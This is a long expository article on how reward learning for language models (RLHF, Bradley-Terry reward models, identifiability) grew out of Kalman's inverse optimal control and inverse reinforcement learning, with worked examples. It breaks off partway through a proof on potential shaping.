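# What reward learning for language models inherited from inverse optimal control

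## Costs, rewards and what behaviour can reveal about them

Reward learning means estimating a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, from what people do or choose. In control theory the problem dates from 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which costs a given control law minimises, and control theorists call it inverse optimal control. Machine-learning researchers took it up around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. Since 2019 developers have used a version of it to train language models, estimating the reward from people's choices between two answers. In all three fields, many different scores can explain the same behaviour, so even unlimited observations may not be enough to choose among them.

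### From reward to behaviour, and back

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. In this example, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". Control theorists usually reverse the sign of the reward and speak of a *cost function*, which the agent minimises. They call the policy a *control law*.

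Heating a cold room pays off only after a while, so the agent has to add up rewards over time. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$; with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 today. The best policy maximises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

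where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

The *forward problem* is to find the optimal policy from the reward and the physics of the room. The *inverse problem* is to find the reward from the policy, or from a record of its behaviour. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the goal of inverse reinforcement learning as estimating a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal.

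Suppose the temperature rises half a degree each minute the heater is on and falls half a degree each minute it is off. An observer sees the heater turn on below 70°F and off at 70°F. This behaviour is consistent with a reward of 1 within 2° of 70°F, a reward of 2 within the same band, a reward of 1 within 3°, or a penalty equal to the distance from 70°F. The observed rule is a best policy under each of these, though under some of them other rules are just as good. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes all rules equally good.

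An observer who only wants to predict the heater's behaviour can ignore this ambiguity, but it matters to a landlord who wants to save fuel by letting the room stay between 67 and 67.5°F. Doing so would lose none of the reward if the true reward is the 3° band, but all of it if the true reward is the 2° band.

The observer also assumed that the thermostat makes no mistakes. That assumption is hard to defend for people, so reward learning needs a *choice model*, which is an assumed link between what people want and what they do or choose that allows for mistakes.

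### How comparisons train a language model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe three stages. Developers first take a model trained to predict text and train it further on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model* later. Next, they collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

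The comparisons come from *labellers*, people who say which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, but the label does not show whether this was because it was right, longer or careful.

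Preference data usually does not show how strong each preference was. Some early projects had labellers use an eight-point scale running from one answer to the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

The *reward model* is typically a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect such numbers to choices, standard training assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

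$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The log-odds of preferring one answer equal its reward minus the other's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to derive the formula. A labeller perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer whose reward seems larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the labeller's choices have the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

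Labellers differ in how closely their choices track the reward. A more general version of the formula multiplies the reward difference by a number $b$, the *choice sharpness*. When $b$ is near 0, the labeller chooses almost at random, and when $b$ is large, the labeller nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Some researchers estimate $b$ separately for each person. Standard training sets $b$ to 1 for everyone, which also fixes the units of the reward, because the formula depends only on the product of $b$ and the reward difference.

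For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Minimising the average loss over all pairs is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labellers' choices. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

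In the last stage the language model itself is the policy $\pi$, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The prompts come from a fixed list, so an answer leads to no further state, and developers normally leave out discounting. They do add a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

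The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of answers have shifted, and $\beta$ is the *penalty strength*. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and strong optimisation tends to find its errors. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that the trained model drifts towards text unlike anything in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

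In theory this objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Computing the solution exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

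### Where reward models stand in 2026

Learning from comparisons is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert divides the training that follows text prediction into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs the code. Preference tuning mainly addresses style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Liu and colleagues also regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality. DeepSeek's experience with its R1 reasoning model supports this view. Zeng and colleagues report that a version trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages in its answers, and that the company added later stages, including preference learning, to improve the model's language.

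Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the user sees the one with the highest score, with no further training. Another language model can supply the comparisons instead of people, at much lower cost. The leading developers have not made public how they mix human and machine labels.

Sources disagree somewhat about how widely Bradley–Terry scores are still used. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a field that has shifted to generative reward models, which reason in words before they judge. Lambert writes that most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models and that generative judges tend to trail them on reward-model benchmarks. A third format is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic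 check exists. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubric-guided and generative rewards matter in large-scale training. The formats probably coexist, but outsiders cannot check how much each is used.

The newer formats still require someone to choose a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even where a program can verify correctness, someone has to decide what else to reward and by how much.

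### Whether any reward fits, and whether only one does

A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The *feasible set* contains every reward function that predicts the observed data. For the thermostat, it includes both bands, the distance penalty, and the zero reward. A feasible set is a problem if it is empty or has more than one member.

*Uniqueness* fails for comparisons because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 for two answers therefore predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function that maximises the likelihood is in general not unique, but that fixing the reward of a reference answer makes it so.

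*Existence* can fail too, and their example uses only three people and three answers. From best to worst, one person ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, but when the choices are pooled, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each two times out of three. A Bradley–Terry reward would have to put answer 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, which no set of numbers can do.

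Training on such data gives no obvious sign of a problem. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, although the true figure is 67%. The average loss settles at 0.69, compared with 0.64 for perfect predictions, and a developer could easily attribute the gap to noisy labelling.

Preferences can fail to fit a Bradley–Terry reward even without a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If answer 1 beats answer 2 at two to one, and answer 2 beats answer 3 at two to one, then answer 1 must beat answer 3 at four to one, or 80% of the time. If labellers actually choose answer 1 over answer 3 95% of the time, no Bradley–Terry reward fits, even though the order of the answers is clear. The problem here is the choice model, and a different one might fit these preferences with a single reward. But no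 single reward can fit the preferences of the three people above under any model that gives the higher-scoring answer the better chance of being chosen.

More data of the same kind solves neither problem, and solving one can make the other worse. Giving each labeller a separate reward function would fit the three people exactly, but it would require identifying three functions instead of one, and it would not settle which of them the language model should maximise.

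### Testing a data source against a use

Having several rewards in the feasible set is not always a nuisance. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when it is. Let $f$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate, and let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever the user needs, such as a best policy. The data source suffices for the use if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

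$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Data are sufficient for a given use if all the rewards that fit them equally well give the same result in that use. The thermostat record is sufficient for predicting the heater in the same room, but not for answering the landlord's question, because the 2° and 3° bands produce the same record and lead to opposite advice.

Whether the data are sufficient therefore depends on what they will be used for. Suppose someone's choices reveal only that they prefer A to B and B to C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The order is enough to pick the best outcome, but not to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The toss is worth 5 on average, so B is the better choice under the first set of rewards and the toss is better under the second.

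Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is everything that can be computed from it. A cleverer algorithm applied to the same ranking of outcomes therefore cannot settle the coin toss; that requires other data or a further assumption.

The test is reliable only if $f$ correctly describes how the data were generated. For language models, this means that labellers must choose in the way the assumed choice model describes. If they don't, training can produce a reward function outside the true feasible set, and passing the test is then no reassurance.

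Researchers disagree about what this ambiguity implies. Some consider it harmless, because the rewards that comparisons cannot distinguish all lead to the same trained model. Others think it can be removed by observing people in several environments or tasks, which rules out rewards that a single task would leave possible. A more pessimistic view is that behaviour cannot distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, because the same choice could be a sensible step towards one goal or a mistake in pursuing another, and observers cannot tell from the choice which choice model to use. There may also be no single reward to recover, if people disagree as the three labellers did, or if a person's preferences change with time and with how the options are presented.

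## Kalman's inverse problem and its first use on people

Around 1960 control engineers learned to solve the forward problem for a large class of machines. Kalman had shown that if a system obeys linear equations, and its cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, then the best control law is linear too. It multiplies each deviation by a number, the *gain*, and feeds the result back as control. Engineers can compute the gains from the weights by solving a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, but they still have to choose the weights. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) reports that they usually picked some weights, computed the gains, looked at how the system responded, and changed the weights until they liked the response. Apollo's designers mainly worked this way.

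Engineers in such work treated the cost function more as something to adjust than as a statement of what anybody wanted. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a study for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) quote two engineers who had admitted in 1963 that their real criterion was the judgement they applied while trying out weights. Obermayer and Muckler also doubted that a single number could express everything people expect of even a simple machine.

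### Kalman's question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman posed the inverse problem: given a control law, find every *performance index*, his term for the total cost, that the law minimises. He knew the objection that any choice of index is arbitrary. According to Obermayer and Muckler, he still thought the problem worth studying because it might reveal "general properties shared by all optimal control laws" and separate the laws that are optimal in some sense from those that are not.

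Kalman made five assumptions. The *plant*, the system being controlled, obeys linear equations with constant coefficients. The control law is also linear with constant coefficients. The controller can measure every state variable directly. The cost is quadratic with constant coefficients. There is only one control variable, such as a heater setting or a rudder angle.

Bellman and Kalaba (1963) posed the inverse problem before Kalman, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a ten-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation. They started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, looked for the cost function or functions for which that policy is optimal, and found methods of solution in some simple cases. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, Yokoyama's doctoral thesis (1969), nevertheless calls Kalman's study the first publication on the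 subject. Kalman went further in one respect, by giving a complete analysis for the class of systems he had chosen.

That class was narrow partly by design. Obermayer and Muckler point out that if an analyst may choose any cost, then every control system is optimal for some cost, even an unstable system. The question is meaningful only if some costs are ruled out.

### One variable, worked through

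Take a room whose temperature is $x$ degrees away from its target, and suppose it drifts back on its own at a rate $a$. The control $u$ is extra heating or cooling, which the controller can now set to any strength instead of just on or off:

$$\dot x = -ax + u, \qquad u = -Kx.$$

The observer knows $a$ and sees the gain $K$. The question is which weights $Q$ and $R$ make this law the best one for the total cost

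$$\int_0^\infty \big(Qx^2 + Ru^2\big)\,dt .$$

Suppose the law is optimal, and write $Px^2$ for the cost still to come when the deviation is $x$. Along the best path, the cost paid at each moment must equal the rate at which the remaining cost falls, and no other choice of $u$ can do better. In symbols,

$$0 = \min_u\big\{Qx^2 + Ru^2 + 2Px(-ax+u)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -(P/R)x$. The observed gain is therefore $K = P/R$, which means $P = RK$. Putting $u=-Kx$ and $P=RK$ back into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ leaves $Q + RK^2 - 2RKa - 2RK^2 = 0$, or

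$$Q = RK(K+2a).$$

With $a = 1$ and $K = 1$, the formula gives $Q = 3R$. The pair $(Q,R) = (3,1)$ fits, and so does $(6,2)$, because doubling a cost does not change which law minimises it. The formula therefore fixes only the ratio $Q/R$. Standard reward-model training removes the same freedom of scale by setting the choice sharpness $b$ to 1.

We can check this answer for a room that starts one degree off target, with weights 3 and 1. The total cost is 1 under the observed law, 1.5 with no control, and about 1.17 with a gain of 2. The higher gain makes the room recover faster, but the extra heater use outweighs that benefit.

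If this were the only ambiguity, it would hardly matter, because the ratio carries over to other rooms. In a room with no drift of its own ($a = 0$), for example, both pairs predict the same new gain, $\sqrt 3$ or about 1.73.

### Control laws that no cost explains

A stable law can still fail to be optimal. Change the plant to $\dot x = x + u$, a system that runs away from its target when nobody controls it. This is the case $a = -1$. A gain of 1.5 stabilises it, because the deviation then shrinks as $\dot x = -0.5x$. But with $R = 1$ the formula gives

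$$Q = 1.5 \times (1.5 - 2) = -0.75,$$

so the controller would have to like being off target.

This is because a higher gain reduces both deviation and effort. Starting from a deviation of 1, a gain of 1.5 accumulates a squared deviation of 1 and a squared effort of 2.25, while a gain of 2 reduces these to 0.5 and 2. With the lower gain, the deviation lasts longer, so the controller uses more effort in total to correct it. No positive weights can make a control law optimal when another law does better on both terms, so the feasible set here is empty unless the analyst allows negative weights. The same is true for every gain between 1 and 2.

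Kalman found a test for the defect that does not involve costs. An engineer cuts the loop at the control, sends in a steady oscillation with frequency $\omega$, and measures the signal that the feedback returns. The ratio of the returned signal, with its sign reversed, to the signal sent in is $L(j\omega)$. It is a complex number because the signal can change in both size and timing. In the one-variable case, $L(j\omega) = K/(j\omega + a)$. Engineers call $1 + L$ the *return difference*. They had long cared about its size because feedback divides the effect of a small variation in a component by that amount. Kalman's central theorem is that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of $1 + L(j\omega)$ is at least 1 at every frequency.

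In one variable the theorem takes a line to verify:

$$|1+L(j\omega)|^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + (a+K)^2}{\omega^2+a^2} = 1 + \frac{Q/R}{\omega^2+a^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at least 1 exactly when $Q/R$ is not negative. Every optimal law in Kalman's class therefore keeps the size of $1+L$ at 1 or more, whatever the weights, which is one of the general properties he was looking for. For the runaway plant with a gain of 1.5, however, the size of $1+L$ is 0.5 at very low frequencies, so the feedback doubles the effect of component variations there instead of reducing it.

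With two controls, a law can fail to be optimal in another way. Yokoyama reviews work by Suga, who showed that a certain product of the gains, the effort weights and the matrix through which the controls enter must be symmetric. Kalman did not need this condition because it holds automatically with one control. Suppose a controller can change two deviations directly, $\dot x_1 = u_1$ and $\dot x_2 = u_2$, and follows the law $u_1 = -(x_1+x_2)$, $u_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both deviations spiral in to zero. No positive effort weights make this law optimal, because an optimal law moves down the slope of the remaining cost, adjusted for the effort weights, and a slope has no circling part. The three labellers whose majority choices ran in a circle posed a similar difficulty for a single reward.

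### What a cross term changes

All of these results depend on a cost with separate terms for deviation and effort. Suppose the analyst also allows a term in their product:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(Qx^2 + 2Sxu + Ru^2\big)\,dt .$$

The same derivation now gives $K = (P+S)/R$ and $Q = RK(K+2a) - 2aS$. For the well-behaved room with $a = K = R = 1$ this becomes

$$Q = 3 - 2S,$$

and every value of $S$ fits. The ratio of $Q$ to $R$, which looked like a fact about the controller, is no longer fixed.

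The extra freedom arises because the new cost differs from the original, $3x^2+u^2$, by the time derivative of $Sx^2$. The added terms are $2Sxu - 2Sx^2$, which equal that derivative because $\dot x = -x+u$. Over the whole run they add up to the final value of $Sx^2$ minus its starting value. The final value is zero for any law that brings the room back to its target, and the starting value does not depend on the law, so the addition shifts the total cost of all such laws by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The discrete-time version is called *potential shaping*.

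Nor does it rely on strange costs. For every $S$ between $-3$ and 1 the cost is non-negative at each moment. At $S = 1$ the weight $Q$ is also 1, and the cost is

$$x^2 + 2xu + u^2 = (x+u)^2 .$$

The law $u = -x$ makes this cost zero at all times, so it is optimal. But the cost penalises only departures from $u = -x$, so it describes a controller with a habit, while $3x^2+u^2$ describes one with a goal. The two controllers behave identically in this room. In the room without drift, the controller with the goal raises its gain to 1.73, while the one with the habit keeps its gain at 1.

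The same trick works for any linear law, since $(u+Kx)^2$ is zero whenever $u=-Kx$. It makes the gain of 1.5 on the runaway plant optimal, and a version with two squares does the same for the spiral. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved more generally that, if the cost may include a cross term between state and control, every linear system whose control depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to controllers with internal dynamics, provided they are linear and smooth enough. So when cross terms are allowed, we learn nothing about how such a controller behaves from knowing that it is optimal, and Kalman's frequency test is informative only because he excluded these terms.

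Leaving out the cross term does not always restore uniqueness, however. One of Suga's examples, again from Yokoyama's thesis, is a system like a cart on a track, where $y_1$ is the position, $y_2$ the velocity and $u$ the push. The law $u = -(y_1 + \sqrt3\,y_2)$ minimises the total of

$$y_1^2 + \alpha\, y_1y_2 + y_2^2 + u^2$$

for every real number $\alpha$. The effort weight is 1 and there is no product of state and control, yet one weight is completely undetermined. The product $y_1y_2$ is half the time derivative of $y_1^2$, so its total depends only on where the cart starts, given that it ends at rest at zero. The push acts on the velocity and reaches the position only through it, which is why a function of position alone can slip into the cost unnoticed.

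How much freedom remains therefore depends on the number of controls. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, derived equations for all the costs that share a given law, including nonlinear cases. In the linear case, with the effort weights fixed and no cross term between state and control, he found that the state weights are unique only when there are as many independent controls as state variables. The one-variable room meets this condition, but the cart does not. Jameson and Kreindler (1973), whom he cites for their full treatment of the linear problem, give the conditions on the gains under which an acceptable solution exists. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for any two integral costs to produce the same feedback law under fixed dynamics. The earlier quadratic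 results follow as special cases.

### Computing the goals of human operators

Within a year of Kalman's paper, Obermayer and Muckler applied his approach to people. They studied operators in tracking tasks, who watch a display of the error between where something is and where it should be, and move a control to bring the error to zero. Researchers had long suspected that trained operators optimise something. McRuer and Krendel wrote in 1957 that they would find it hard to specify the optimum, but they were confident that operators adapt and optimise by some internal criterion.

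Earlier studies had guessed the criterion and compared people's performance with it. In 1960, Leonard varied the constants in models of human operators to see whether other values would have given a smaller mean squared error. He concluded that trained people often come close to the minimum, within their physical limits. One exception was a simulated F-80 aircraft, where the subject controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. The aileron control was poor as measured by mean squared error, but this may have been a sensible way to divide attention. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to compute the criterion from people's behaviour instead of guessing it.

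They used linear models that other researchers had already fitted to operators' responses, and ran no new experiment. McRuer and Krendel had collected models from Elkind, Russell and the Franklin Institute, and a later set came from Adams. Most conditions had a single subject. They treated each operator's model and the machine as one control system, assumed it was optimal, and had a computer run Kalman's equations backwards to find the weights. They gave no weight to the state at the end of a trial, because nobody had told the subjects to finish in a particular position. Adams's models contained two identical lags, which the method could not handle, so they made the lags slightly different and checked that the answers converged as the difference shrank.

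The equations did not contain enough information to give an answer, so Obermayer and Muckler had to decide four things that the records did not determine: the scale of the cost, its form, which parts of the behaviour were errors, and what the operator could perceive.

Scale was the easiest to deal with. Obermayer and Muckler set $R$, the weight on effort, to 1 for everyone. This is harmless for one operator but makes comparisons between operators ambiguous. If one has $Q = 100$ and another has $Q = 400$, the second may care four times as much about accuracy, or may mind effort only a quarter as much. The instructions didn't help, because experimenters usually asked only vaguely for less error and didn't say how much effort it was worth. Obermayer and Muckler wrote that until experimenters did better, they would be studying "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their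 own whimsy".

For the simplest task, direct control of position, their calculation reduces to the one-variable formula with $R=1$, $Q = K(K+2a)$. When $K$ is large compared with $a$, this is roughly $K^2$, so an operator with a constant goal should keep $K$ roughly constant. Elkind and Forgie had reported in 1959 that this approximately held across several kinds of input signal, and Obermayer and Muckler found that encouraging. But the weights they computed from Elkind's models, though all positive, range from about 7 to about 500, a tenfold range in $K$. Either the goal changed with the signal, or the quadratic cost does not describe the goal well.

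The form of the cost needed a stronger assumption. A system with three state variables has six independent state weights, counting those on products of two variables, and with $R=1$ the control law determines only three of them. Obermayer and Muckler kept the weights on the three squares, the diagonal of the $Q$ matrix, and set the others to zero because, they said, the task did not require the variables to be correlated. In the cart example, the same choice would have made $\alpha$ zero whatever the operator wanted. They also acknowledged that using squares was a convention. Sherman had proved in 1958 that for Gaussian signals the predictor with the smallest mean squared error is also best under any symmetric criterion that grows with the size of the error, so someone who minimised the absolute error could behave just like someone who minimised its square.

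The third assumption concerned reaction time. Many of the fitted models include a pure delay between seeing the error and responding to it, but the method did not allow for one. Obermayer and Muckler left the delay out, assuming that it was inadvertent and not part of an attempt to track optimally. This seems reasonable, and the result depends on it. In a loop with $a = 0$, a gain of 5 per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the correction at about 7.9 radians per second arrives so late that it pushes the wrong way. There $L$ is $-0.64$, and the size of $1+L$ falls to 0.36. In any stable loop of this simple kind, adding a delay makes the size of $1+L$ drop below 1 at some frequency. Had they counted the delay as part of the operator's chosen law, Kalman's test would have found no optimal operator anywhere in these data. The same recorded movements also allow a third treatment, in which the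 delay is part of the plant, a bodily limit that a good operator works around, and this would probably have led to different weights again.

Even with these choices, many of the weights came out negative. The pattern is clearest in Adams's data, from a task where the machine added a further lag, so the whole system had three state variables. Obermayer and Muckler computed eight sets of weights. The third weight, $Q_{33}$, is negative in every set, ranging from $-11.9$ to $-64.4$, which, taken literally, would mean that all eight operators preferred larger values of the third variable.

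A short calculation gives a duller explanation. Let the second state variable be the rate of change of the first and the third the rate of change of the second. Write $k_1, k_2, k_3$ for the operator's gains on them, and $c$ for the rate at which the third variable decays on its own. With $R = 1$, Kalman's equations give

$$Q_{33} = k_3^2 + 2c\,k_3 - 2k_2 .$$

The form of model that Adams had fitted contains no response to the third variable, so $k_3 = 0$ and $Q_{33} = -2k_2$. In the first set in the table, $k_2$ is 32.2 and $Q_{33}$ is $-64.4$, and the other seven sets follow the same rule. The form of the model therefore determined the sign, regardless of the subjects' data. Choosing other off-diagonal weights would not have helped, because this equation does not contain them. A cross term between state and control would have removed the problem, but only by using $(u+Kx)^2$, which makes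 each operator optimal at doing what that operator did.

Obermayer and Muckler saw that the negative weights occurred for state variables to which the fitted models did not respond, and they considered several possible explanations. The operators might have been minimising a non-quadratic quantity, such as the absolute error. They might have been estimating the missing variable from the others, as an ideal controller with incomplete measurements would. The method would then have ignored this estimation, which was part of the control law. Or the operators might have responded to the variable too weakly for the experimenters to detect.

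They tried the last idea on one of the fitted models. They added a response to an extra state variable, kept the other constants fixed, and increased the new gain until the weights became acceptable. A moderate gain was enough, and they thought that refitting the whole model to the data might allow a smaller one. Based on the formula above, the same repair should work for Adams's first set. A gain of just over 3 on the third variable, compared with 32 on the second and 73 on the first, raises $Q_{33}$ to zero and leaves the other two weights positive.

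So a small response, perhaps too small for the instruments of the time to detect, distinguishes an operator who seems to want larger deviations from one who dislikes them in the ordinary way. The inferred goal depended on what the analysts believed the operator could perceive. The same difficulty arises when labellers see only part of what a language model did. Obermayer and Muckler had no independent measurement of what their operators perceived, and they called their investigation exploratory.

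## Which rewards fit a demonstrated policy

Kalman's method requires a linear system and a quadratic cost. The problem of a driver choosing between two roads in partly random traffic meets neither requirement. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inferring rewards from behaviour in a much more general setting, and called the problem inverse reinforcement learning. One motive was scientific, since people and animals act on rewards that nobody can observe directly. Another was to help machines learn a task by inferring the demonstrator's reward.

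The general setting is the *Markov decision process*. It has the same ingredients as the thermostat problem, plus the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with observing that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique solution, even if the observer knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

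### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that fit a demonstrated policy. They wanted to recover the reward, not just copy the behaviour, because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

Suppose each state has its own reward, and label the actions so that the demonstrator always takes $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards and $P_a$ the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. The value $V$ of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

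$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R .$$

The reward in the present state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so actions differ only in where they lead. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, derives, the policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In symbols, $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$, or

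$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

in every state and for every other action $a$.

As with the thermostat, a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Any constant reward also fits, because it makes all states worth the same, so no action can lead to a better one.

Take three rooms in a row. Someone always walks to the right, one room per step, and stays in room 3 on arrival. The alternative at each step is to go left, or to stay put if already in room 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Ng and Russell's condition comes down to two inequalities:

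$$R_3 \ge R_2, \qquad 0.9R_3 + 0.1R_2 \ge R_1 .$$

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three rooms satisfy both. So do 0, −5 and 1, which describe someone who puts up with an unpleasant middle room to reach the last one. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 also satisfy both, and they describe someone who likes each room better than the one before. If somebody locked room 3, a walker with the second set of rewards would stay in room 1, and a walker with the third would settle in room 2.

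Ng and Russell added rules for picking one reward from the set. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's actions are better than the next-best actions by as wide a margin as possible. Since multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, they limited the size of each reward. They also subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favors rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

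For the three rooms, the margins in value add up to $3.8R_3 - 1.8R_2 - 2R_1$. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the method without a penalty chooses −1, −1 and 1 for rooms 1, 2 and 3. When $\lambda$ passes 1.8, the reward in room 2 becomes zero. When it passes 2, the reward in room 1 does too, leaving only the reward at the destination. Past 3.8 all three are zero, which is the solution that the rules were supposed to exclude. The walker's behaviour is the same throughout and allows room 2 to be worse than room 1, but no value of $\lambda$ produces such a reward. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell thought other rules might be useful.

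Observers usually have some recorded journeys rather than a complete policy. For this case, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of state features, such as a car's average speed. Their algorithm starts a list with one random policy and looks for weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy on the list. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats.

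Some later researchers keep the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. These constraints remove the ambiguity of scale and rule out the zero reward, but they still allow a constant reward.

### Potential shaping

The zero reward is easy to recognise and discard, but a much larger family of alternatives is harder to notice. Computer scientists found it while working on a different problem. A learning program makes slow progress if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so programmers often add smaller rewards along the way. Randløv and Alstrøm did this in 1998 for a program learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the program rode in circles with a radius of 20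 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reproduce the problem with small numbers. Each step has a reward of $-1$, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give $2 - 1 = 1$, so the rider can collect rewards forever without arriving.

The 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell, offers a safe way to add such rewards. The programmer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

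$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. The bicycle problem has no discounting, so if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 3 extra and a step back loses 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

The general proof takes a few lines. Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the additions, each with its discount, are

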